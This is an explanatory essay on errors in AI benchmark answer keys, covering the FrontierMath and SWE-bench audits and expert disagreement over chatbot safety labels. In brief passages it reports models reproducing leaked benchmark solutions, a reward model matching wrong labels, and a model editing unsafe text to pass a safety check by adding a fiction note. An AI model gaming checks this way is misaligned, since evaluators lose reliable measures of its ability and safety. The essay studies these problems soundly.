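Answer keys can also be wrong in mathematics and programming, where correct answers seem easier to establish than for borderline biopsies because a calculation has one right result and a program either works or fails. In 2026, auditors found errors in about two-fifths of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark. They also found so many faults in two popular programming benchmarks that OpenAI withdrew its support for both.

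### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its hundreds of new problems, each of which would typically take a specialist hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) explains that a program marks the answers, for example by checking for an exact match. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems.

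Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks and promised more reviews and bigger rewards for finding errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a slightly higher estimate of 7% for the original release, but reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

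In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group believed that most of the flags were valid, but it wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. A month later it released a second version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
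|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems are 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that model rankings are similar on the new version but "scores are higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

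One would expect this if the old errors mostly denied credit for correct answers. If all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 had done so, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the first version. If the faults were also spread evenly across easy and hard problems, a model that could solve 87% of the problems would have scored about 50%. Every model would have lost roughly the same fraction of its score, so the rankings would have changed little.

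The errors probably also misled people about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its test runs and counted 165 of 290 problems (57%) that some model had solved at least once. It estimated that the same models would never solve more than 70%, however many times they were run. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. As a check, it had run GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, without a single success. But a wrong answer in the key would produce the same result as a problem that is too hard. The 10% allowance now looks much too small, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty.

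### Why expert review missed so much

The estimate of 1 in 20 counted only the errors that second reviewers noticed. If the true rate was already near 42%, they noticed about one faulty problem in eight. This figure is rough because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have counted errors differently, but the gap between 5% and 42% is far too large to be explained by an unlucky sample.

The most likely reason is that a proper check takes a long time. To test an answer independently, a reviewer has to solve the problem without looking at the author's solution, which may take days. Reading through the solution to see whether each step seems right is much quicker, but a reviewer who does this starts from the author's assumptions and can easily miss the author's mistake.

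The form of the answers makes these mistakes harder to spot. If an author counts one case twice, the argument may still look sound even though the final number is wrong. Long answers, such as 30-digit numbers, stop models from guessing, but reviewers can't tell at a glance when one is wrong.

The early models could not help identify faulty problems either, because a model that solves 2% of problems disagrees with the key on almost all of them, whether or not the key is right. A strong model's disagreements are more informative, but how often they reveal a real fault depends on how many problems are faulty. Suppose a model solves 90% of the sound problems and never matches the key on the faulty ones. If 42% of problems are faulty, 88% of its disagreements with the key reveal a real fault. If only 5% are faulty, about a third do.

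### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The answer key is a set of tests that the model cannot see, and a solution has to pass all of them. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the change has not broken anything else.

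Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of them, with three experts independently reviewing each task. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls them a "human-validated subset". AI companies soon began routinely reporting scores on it.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. All of these had passed the earlier screening by three experts.

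OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which must have been in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software introduced that parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of having leaked into training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

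The recommendation did not last. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then examined these by two routes:

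- Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clears up an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This route found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

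OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro.

The two routes support each other less than they appear to, because both started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445. If one in ten of those is also broken, the engineers' total rises to about 40%. The routes also differed on what was wrong. Where the agents had assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task.

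### Wrong answers, vague questions and bad tests

Auditors count several different faults in the 42% and the 30%, so these figures are not shares of wrong answers. The faults need different repairs and can push scores in opposite directions.

The simplest fault in an answer key is a plain mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One includes a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. The published answer was 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. Such a mistake is easy to correct without changing the question.

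In the programming benchmarks, the experts' solution is often fine and the trouble lies in the description or the tests:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The key gives 60 bytes instead of 52 | Lowers them |
| Underspecified question | The tests check three repairs, but the description mentions one | Lowers them |
| Overly strict test | The tests look for a function by a name that the description never gives | Lowers them |
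| Misleading question | The description contradicts what the tests require | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage test | An incomplete repair passes | Raises them |

The overly strict test in the table comes from the Pylint project. The developers who fixed the problem had created a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests fail if no function has that name. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would get no credit. According to OpenAI, 35.5% of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests of this kind, and another 18.8% had tests for features the description left out.

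OpenAI traces these faults to how open-source developers work. They write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. Such tests were good enough for those developers, but they do not define what every correct solution must do. Rewriting the description or the tests changes the task somewhat, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. FrontierMath has the same mixture of problems, since Epoch AI counts fatal ambiguities and faults in the marking program as errors along with wrong answers.

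Even with a correct answer key, faulty marking software can produce meaningless scores. One cybersecurity benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the software counted stray letters in the error messages as answers, so the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On another task, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable. The software ignored the rest, and because both readable answers were correct, the model scored 100%.

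### How auditors find suspect items

Experts cannot solve every item again, so auditors use AI models to decide where they should look. One method is to look for items on which many models agree with each other but not with the key. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions and flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same answer and the key had a different one. This produced 1,140 flags. They then gave GPT-5.4 access to authoritative sources, such as official databases of software vulnerabilities, and used it to check 998 of the flagged questions:

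| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

In nearly two-thirds of the cases, most models agreed on the same wrong answer. An auditor who replaced the key with the majority's answer would have fixed 238 questions and broken 653, and the models' scores would still have risen. Berriche and colleagues point out that 23.8% is the share of flags that were right, not the benchmarks' error rate.

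A second method takes account of how good each model is. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the whole table of results. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with ability 2 answers correctly 88% of the time and one with ability −1 answers correctly 27% of the time. Suppose the question has four options and the key marks a wrong one as correct. If the models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, the strong model will match the key only 4% of the time and the weak one 24%. A question on which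 weak models outscore strong ones may therefore have a wrong key.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used item response theory to build an error detector and applied it to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Among all flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

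This is far better than a simple majority, but if 3% of unflagged items are faulty, a large benchmark can still contain many errors. In a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 items with 500 flagged, the detector would find 405 faulty items and miss 285. Strong models may also share a misconception that weaker ones lack, which would look the same in the statistics as an error in the key.

The third method uses AI agents to inspect the task itself. An agent can run the tests, look for missing instructions and work through the reference solution, so it can find faults that don't show up in the scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used agents to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported critical issues in over 25.7% of them. They had experts check how often the agents were right, and compared the results with faults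 that outsiders had reported.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that such an audit of 50 complex tasks with five models costs under $15. But it warns that experts still have to review the findings, and that the models' ratings of their own confidence and of a fault's severity are not calibrated, so a task marked "critical" may be fine.

### Correcting only the failures

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that o3 had often failed. That was a sensible way to learn why models were still failing, but it is a poor way to correct a score. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 tasks, with 60 tests that reject a correct solution and 60 that accept an incomplete one:

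| | Marked as passed | Marked as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model solved the task | 740 | 60 |
| Model did not solve the task | 60 | 140 |

The model solved 800 of 1,000 tasks, and its reported score is also 80% because wrongful passes and wrongful failures cancel out. Auditors now check only the 200 reported failures and give the model credit for the 60 that were unfair. Each correction makes the key more accurate, but the model's score rises to 86%, further from the true 80%. Checking only the failures has introduced a form of verification bias.

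The two OpenAI audits suggest that this risk is real. The two main faults in SWE-bench Verified both lower scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, the filter did not select tasks only because models had failed them, and auditors also found tests that let incomplete repairs pass. These tests were the most common fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Some of the score inflation in SWE-bench Verified may therefore have gone unnoticed, apart from code that passes good tests but that a project's maintainers would reject.

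A model can also score higher on a wrong answer key because it has learned the key's errors. Land found that one leading reward model (a model that scores replies as a stand-in for human preferences) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The developers may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. An audit of this model's failures would miss most of the wrong labels, because the model had matched them.

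Auditing only the tasks that o3 failed can also favor o3 over other models. The auditor will find the tests that were unfair to o3, but won't correct other tasks that a rival model may have failed for equally bad reasons.

FrontierMath is less exposed to these problems. When an answer is a very long number, a model is unlikely to match a wrong key unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author or has seen the answer, so nearly every error in the key lowers scores. With multiple-choice questions and software tests, auditors need to check a random sample of passes as well as failures. This takes more work, because most passes are deserved and the undeserved ones look the same.

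### When the models help to correct the key

The other danger is that a model under test helps decide what counts as correct. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models in the cybersecurity audit and also checked the flags. One error can lead it to vote for the wrong answer, find the key at fault, and then gain a point under a revised key that contains the same error. The same concern applies to OpenAI's use of Codex agents to audit a benchmark used to evaluate its own models.

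Berriche and colleagues had some protection against this. They limited GPT-5.4 to authoritative sources, and its verdicts favored the key over the majority of models 65% of the time, which would be unexpected if it simply favored the popular answer. Two people also independently checked 50 of its verdicts and, after settling their differences, confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were wrong and two could not be settled from the cited evidence. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The researchers also left the published answers unchanged when they rescored the models, so GPT-5.4's verdicts did not raise its own score.

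Human reviewers can confirm errors that earlier reviewers missed, because checking a specific objection is much easier than finding an unknown error. A mathematician may miss an error in a long solution but, if told that a particular step counts a case twice, can check that step in minutes. A fluent explanation can still persuade reviewers too easily, which is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that engineers form their own view first.

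This works only if the proposed correction comes with a reason that others can check. Anyone can confirm the packet length by addition, or reproduce the error message that the missing function name in Pylint produces. Other corrections are more doubtful. In one cybersecurity item, the published key matches one official assessment of a vulnerability's severity, and GPT-5.4 chose another from the same database record. Its choice was reasonable because the description mentions only a risk to the system's availability, but this is more a dispute between two authorities than a mistake in the key. In another item, GPT-5.4 marked the key as missing at least one correct option, but the passage it cited supports an option already in the key. Readers can see that this correction needs another look because the researchers published the evidence.

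There is often no such evidence for preferences between chatbot replies. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human judgments about which of two replies is better. An automated filter picked out 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of their labels wrong. At least two of three models from different companies agreed on 118 of these errors, and all three agreed on 38. The paper attributes the gap mainly to how strict each model was about calling a label wrong. The chatbots under test tended to agree with the AI judges rather than the human labels. The models may have been right, or they may have shared a taste that the human raters did not.

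If a correction had copied one model's errors into the key, that model should have moved up the rankings. The rankings on FrontierMath stayed similar, so this is unlikely to have happened on a large scale. Rankings can shift even when the answers don't change. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and marking software on their eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. But an error that all the models share would raise every score without changing the order. The rankings are therefore better evidence that Claude Fable 5 was ahead of its rivals than that it could solve 87% of the problems. That figure depends on how well the mathematicians checked the new key.

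## Experts who disagree about what a safe reply is

When clinicians disagree about a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, often no calculation or official record can settle the matter, but evaluators have to give the reply a gold label anyway. What evaluators should do depends on why the clinicians disagree.

### Three causes of disagreement

Sometimes a rater slips, for example by misreading the reply or the instructions. Sometimes the item lacks information, and each rater fills the gap with a different guess. And sometimes raters see the same facts but have different standards for a good reply. Evaluators can test for each cause:

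| Cause | Test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the rater the item and the instructions again | The rater changes the label |
| Missing information | Add the missing context | The raters' labels move together |
| Different standards | Ask for reasons | The raters agree on the facts but want different things from the reply |

DICES, a public dataset of safety labels, has examples of all three. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and asked a large group of raters whether its last reply was safe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, later fitted simple rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' gold labels. Some raters had marked a conversation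 unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. These raters had misunderstood the task and would probably repeat the mistake unless someone referred them back to the instructions.

*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models simulate people's answers, reprints a DICES item in which the user sends a smiley and says they are fine, and the chatbot ends with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." That line could be considerate or hurtful, depending on what has happened to the user, which the raters couldn't know.

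Other DICES raters objected when the chatbot responded to a user's harmful remark by changing the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe. The two groups had read the same text but disagreed about whether politely changing the subject is enough.

Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision, so asking raters for their reasons can mislead. A more demanding test would be to ask each rater to apply the other's standard. If a strict rater can reproduce a lenient colleague's labels, the two disagree about the standard rather than about what they see in the reply.

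Some disagreements are hard to classify. In one DICES conversation, the user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Some of those who objected may have been judging the user's claim instead of the reply. Some raters may have imagined a joking user and others a sincere one. Or they may have disagreed about whether a chatbot has a duty to correct falsehoods. Clearer instructions could produce agreement, but whoever wrote them would first have to decide whether that duty exists. For this reason, Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an unclear policy and a conflict of values is often blurry.

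### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues examined how well psychiatrists agree about chatbot replies. They wrote prompts about ten risks, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, a user who drank too much might complain about hangovers or only hint at an "elaborate" after-work routine. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 of the prompts.

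Three certified psychiatrists practised with a rubric for 90 minutes. They then rated all 360 replies independently, without knowing which model had written them, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rating and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
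| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

With all factors pooled, differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation in ratings. Psychiatrists do not always agree much better when they can examine a patient. In the trials of the current American diagnostic manual, which Jafari and colleagues cite, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

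The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points), suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). They disagreed least about replies concerning ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although comparing categories from opposite ends of a list of ten makes such a gap easier to find. Replies about suicide or self-harm made up seven of the ten most contested, including the top six.

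The "boundaries" factor covers whether a reply makes the chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. Three other factors also had negative alphas, but those were indistinguishable from zero.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others gave low ones. The small positive ICC suggests otherwise, since it means the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together. A steady gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, because the two raters would never match, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time. The gap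 here was similar, as psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

Later interviews suggested why the three psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly content if there was nothing. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive someone away. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know, and so gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied on boundaries if the reply suggested professional help and did not pretend to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are three coherent, legitimate clinical outlooks.

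One part of their account does not fit the data. They write that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. But on their published rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C's scores were the most favourable of the three. C could have used the scale upside down, but that would mean C thought most replies were likely to cause death or irreversible injury. More plausibly, C found the replies safe but inadequate in other ways, which is still a coherent outlook but differs from the one described in the paper.

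### How much the psychiatrist study can settle

Each outlook had only one representative, so the study cannot separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Another psychiatrist with C's interest in culture might be much more lenient about disclaimers. All three had also trained in the United States.

The study asked the psychiatrists for their reasons but did not use the other two tests for causes of disagreement. They rated each reply once, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their own scores on a second rating. They also saw each reply without any conversation history. B said in the interview that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply, in which case their disagreement would come from missing information. Longer conversations might have brought their scores closer together, although Jafari and colleagues warn that they could also give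 raters more to disagree about.

Even the dispute about boundaries is partly a problem with the rubric. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 is for one that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and doesn't mention that the chatbot is an AI fits neither description. C focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. A better rubric would have covered this common case, but writing it would have required choosing between A's standard and C's.

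The detailed scales may also exaggerate the disagreement about safety. On severity of harm, a 4 means a reply is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so a 4 and a 5 would both be "safe" in a yes-or-no verdict. The averages on the two harm factors all lay between 3.9 and 4.8, which suggests the psychiatrists considered most replies fairly harmless. They might therefore have agreed on a yes-or-no verdict for a large majority of replies. Kappa could still have been low, because they would have had few unsafe replies to agree on. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study, who looked for more specific features, were unanimous on three-quarters of their labels.

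How much experts agree may also depend on which chatbot they are rating. GPT-5's replies caused the most disagreement about boundaries, and Grok-4's caused the most about empathy.

The study is good evidence that qualified psychiatrists who practise together can apply very different standards. It is weaker evidence about how much of the disagreement came from those standards, except on boundaries, where the scores and the interviews fit together well.

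### Treating disagreement as noise

The traditional response to disagreement is to train raters better, tighten the rubric and recruit more people, and it has often worked. When retina specialists looked again at contested photographs, they found lesions that their majority vote had missed, and separate panels then reached similar grades. By comparison, Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists only ninety minutes of practice with a new rubric and did not have them discuss their final ratings.

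More raters would certainly make the average more stable. If *r* is the ICC of a single rating, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With the pooled ICC of 0.27, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of about 0.53. Eleven psychiatrists would raise it to 0.80. For ratings of boundaries, reaching 0.80 would take about 42 psychiatrists, which is expensive but possible for a small set of important replies.

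A stable average can still be a poor label. Suppose A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2. The average is 3, which in the rubric means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the reply. With 42 psychiatrists, the average would depend largely on how many held each view, and so on whom the researchers had recruited.

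Jafari and colleagues also doubt that discussion would help. They argue that longer training could produce conformity, that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible principle, and that there may be no correct answer for discussion to uncover. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These objections are strong when the dispute is about disclaimers, but weaker for a factor such as correctness, where a rater may have missed something. The study did not try discussion, so nobody knows how many of its disagreements discussion would have resolved.

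### Keeping the whole range of opinion

Evaluators can also publish all the opinions instead of reducing them to one label. A majority vote labels a reply "safe" whether 40% of raters consider it unsafe or none do. If evaluators keep the percentages, a crisis service can treat the disputed reply as too risky while another user of the data accepts it. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, warns that averaging out disagreement can leave AI systems with one narrow set of values.

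Majority labels from small panels are also unstable. If 40% of all potential raters would call a reply unsafe, a majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe about 35% of the time. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. For one part of DICES, they recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnic group, to rate all 350 conversations. Another 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United States.

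Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, worked out how to score an AI system without settling on one label. Their system had to pick from 419 skin conditions using only photographs, while a doctor would normally ask the patient questions or order tests. For each case, several dermatologists listed the conditions they thought possible, usually in order of likelihood. Stutz and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

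1. They used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities that could plausibly explain the dermatologists' lists.
2. In each set, they noted the most likely condition.
3. They scored the AI system by how often its top three suggestions included that condition.

In one case, the dermatologists' lists favoured haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, close behind. One AI system suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole, and another suggested haemangioma, melanoma and a mole. If haemangioma were the only gold label, both systems would get full marks. The new method gave the system that included melanoma 100% and the other 70%.

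The most likely condition was considerably uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A system's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible probabilities the researchers used, enough to change which of two similar systems looks better. It was often unclear even whether a condition was low, medium or high risk.

The method avoids false precision but requires some difficult choices. With a different statistical model, the system that missed melanoma scored 52% instead of 70%. Stutz and colleagues also could not reliably estimate how far to trust the dermatologists, so they tried a range of assumptions. They could not tell from the lists alone whether dermatologists had made mistakes or the photographs were too ambiguous. Adding more dermatologists would reduce the effect of mistakes but would not make the photographs less ambiguous.

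Expert disagreement is harder to treat as a probability for safety labels than for most diagnoses in dermatology. A biopsy can show whether a growth is melanoma, so the probabilities given to that diagnosis express uncertainty about a fact. If half of the psychiatrists think a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that they are right, because no test can settle the question.

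The percentages also mix the three causes of disagreement. If 30% of DICES raters call a reply unsafe, some may have strong principles and others may have mistakenly judged the user instead of the reply. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 American raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, but a rule against uniform labels could also exclude someone with a strict standard. Psychiatrist C came close to uniform labels, giving 92% of the replies the same score for boundaries, and had a good reason for doing so.

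Someone also has to choose whose opinions count. The remaining 104 DICES raters included 49 from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older, so the overall percentages give more weight to younger people. A chatbot also has to send one reply even when raters disagree. A developer who blocks every reply that more than 20% of raters call unsafe keeps the minority's view in the data, but choosing 20% is still a policy decision.

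Keeping several answers can still affect which judge model evaluators choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers items for which more than one rating is correct. A rater who finds both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible usually has to pick one, and a judge model that picks the other appears wrong. In the paper's tests, the judge model chosen using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

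### Scoring against a written policy

Developers can instead write a policy that defines a safe reply and score how well a chatbot complies. Readers can see the policy, criticise it and ask for changes, which they cannot do with an average of unexplained opinions. Compliance is also easier to judge consistently. If the policy requires a chatbot to say that it is an AI whenever a user mentions suicide, A and C can agree on whether a reply complies, even though A thinks the requirement is unnecessary.

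In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) used a written decision procedure to label 1,544 Chinese prompts with the response a chatbot should give. If a prompt asks for specific information that would enable harm, the label is "refuse". If it expresses distress or satire without such a request, the label is "safe-redirect", which means acknowledging the message and pointing the user to support or suitable context. If the prompt only looks dangerous, the label is "respond".

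The procedure labeled all 501 prompts about drugs and other illicit trade "refuse" and all 397 satirical prompts "safe-redirect", although Zaghouani and colleagues describe the satire, much of it politically sensitive, as not harmful. A chatbot that discussed a political joke openly and helpfully would score zero on that prompt. Another developer could reasonably choose "respond" for the same prompts and get equally consistent labels.

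If the labels record whether a reply complies with a policy, their validity as a measure of safety depends on whether the policy protects users. To find out, researchers would have to compare outcomes under different policies, or at least show that the policy is based on evidence about what helps people.

Policies also leave gaps. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle that asks AI systems to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which raters could apply in many ways. Narrow rules are easier to apply but easier to satisfy without improving anything. When Oesterling and colleagues had a model edit unsafe texts to pass as safe, it sometimes just added a note that the description was fictional. A chatbot could comply with C's rule by adding "I am an AI" to every reply, even if the rest of its advice was bad.

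When experts disagree about standards, a written policy is the most honest basis for a single safety score, because someone has to choose a standard to produce one. The developer should publish the policy with the score and say which experts objected to it. A policy can't replace careful raters and fuller conversations when the disagreement comes from rating mistakes or missing information.

### When an expert scores like a coin toss

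Many evaluators will keep using majority labels because they are simple and cheap. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* how such labels can make a weak system look as good as an expert. For example, if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin toss will always match one of them.

Their argument treats each expert's label as the flip of a biased coin. If 60% of experts would give each item the majority label, another expert from the same group has an expected accuracy of 60%. That expert has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 such items. If 90% of experts would agree on each item, the chance of scoring 80 or more is 99%. Random guessing between two labels averages about 50% in both cases.

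Experts have a larger advantage over guessing when there are more than two possible labels. A dermatologist who can't decide between haemangioma and melanoma has still ruled out most of the 419 conditions. The problem is most serious when the label is yes or no, as many safety labels are.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the argument on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They compared AI models with three other radiologists who had not helped to set the labels. One task was to say whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker:

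| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

Gemini 3 was only five points behind the radiologists on X-rays where the five had split three to two, but 26 points behind where they were unanimous. The contested X-rays could also mislead researchers who compare two models. Across the conditions tested, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3 on X-rays with a three-to-two vote, but Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

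For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's overall F1 score was 0.66, almost the same as the radiologists' 0.68. On the unanimous X-rays, it was 0.35 for Gemini 3 and 0.70 for the radiologists. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few answers could have changed this difference. Accuracy on the same X-rays was 91% for Gemini 3 and 98% for the radiologists. Reports that separate results by agreement should therefore give the number of positive items in each group.

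The biased coin is also too simple a model of an expert. On support devices, the other radiologists matched a four-to-one majority 90% of the time, instead of the 80% the model predicts. A device is either visible or not, so a lone dissenter has often missed it, and most other radiologists will side with the majority. The same vote about a disclaimer could mean that one in five experts disagrees on principle. Elangovan and colleagues' calculation uses only the vote, so it gives the same result in both cases.

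An invented example shows why evaluators should separate their results in this way. Clinicians label 1,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. On 400 clear replies, another clinician would match the majority 95% of the time, and on 600 contested ones only 55% of the time:

| | Correct on 400 clear replies | Correct on 600 contested replies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another clinician | 380 (95%) | 330 (55%) | 71% |
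| Safety model | 320 (80%) | 390 (65%) | 71% |
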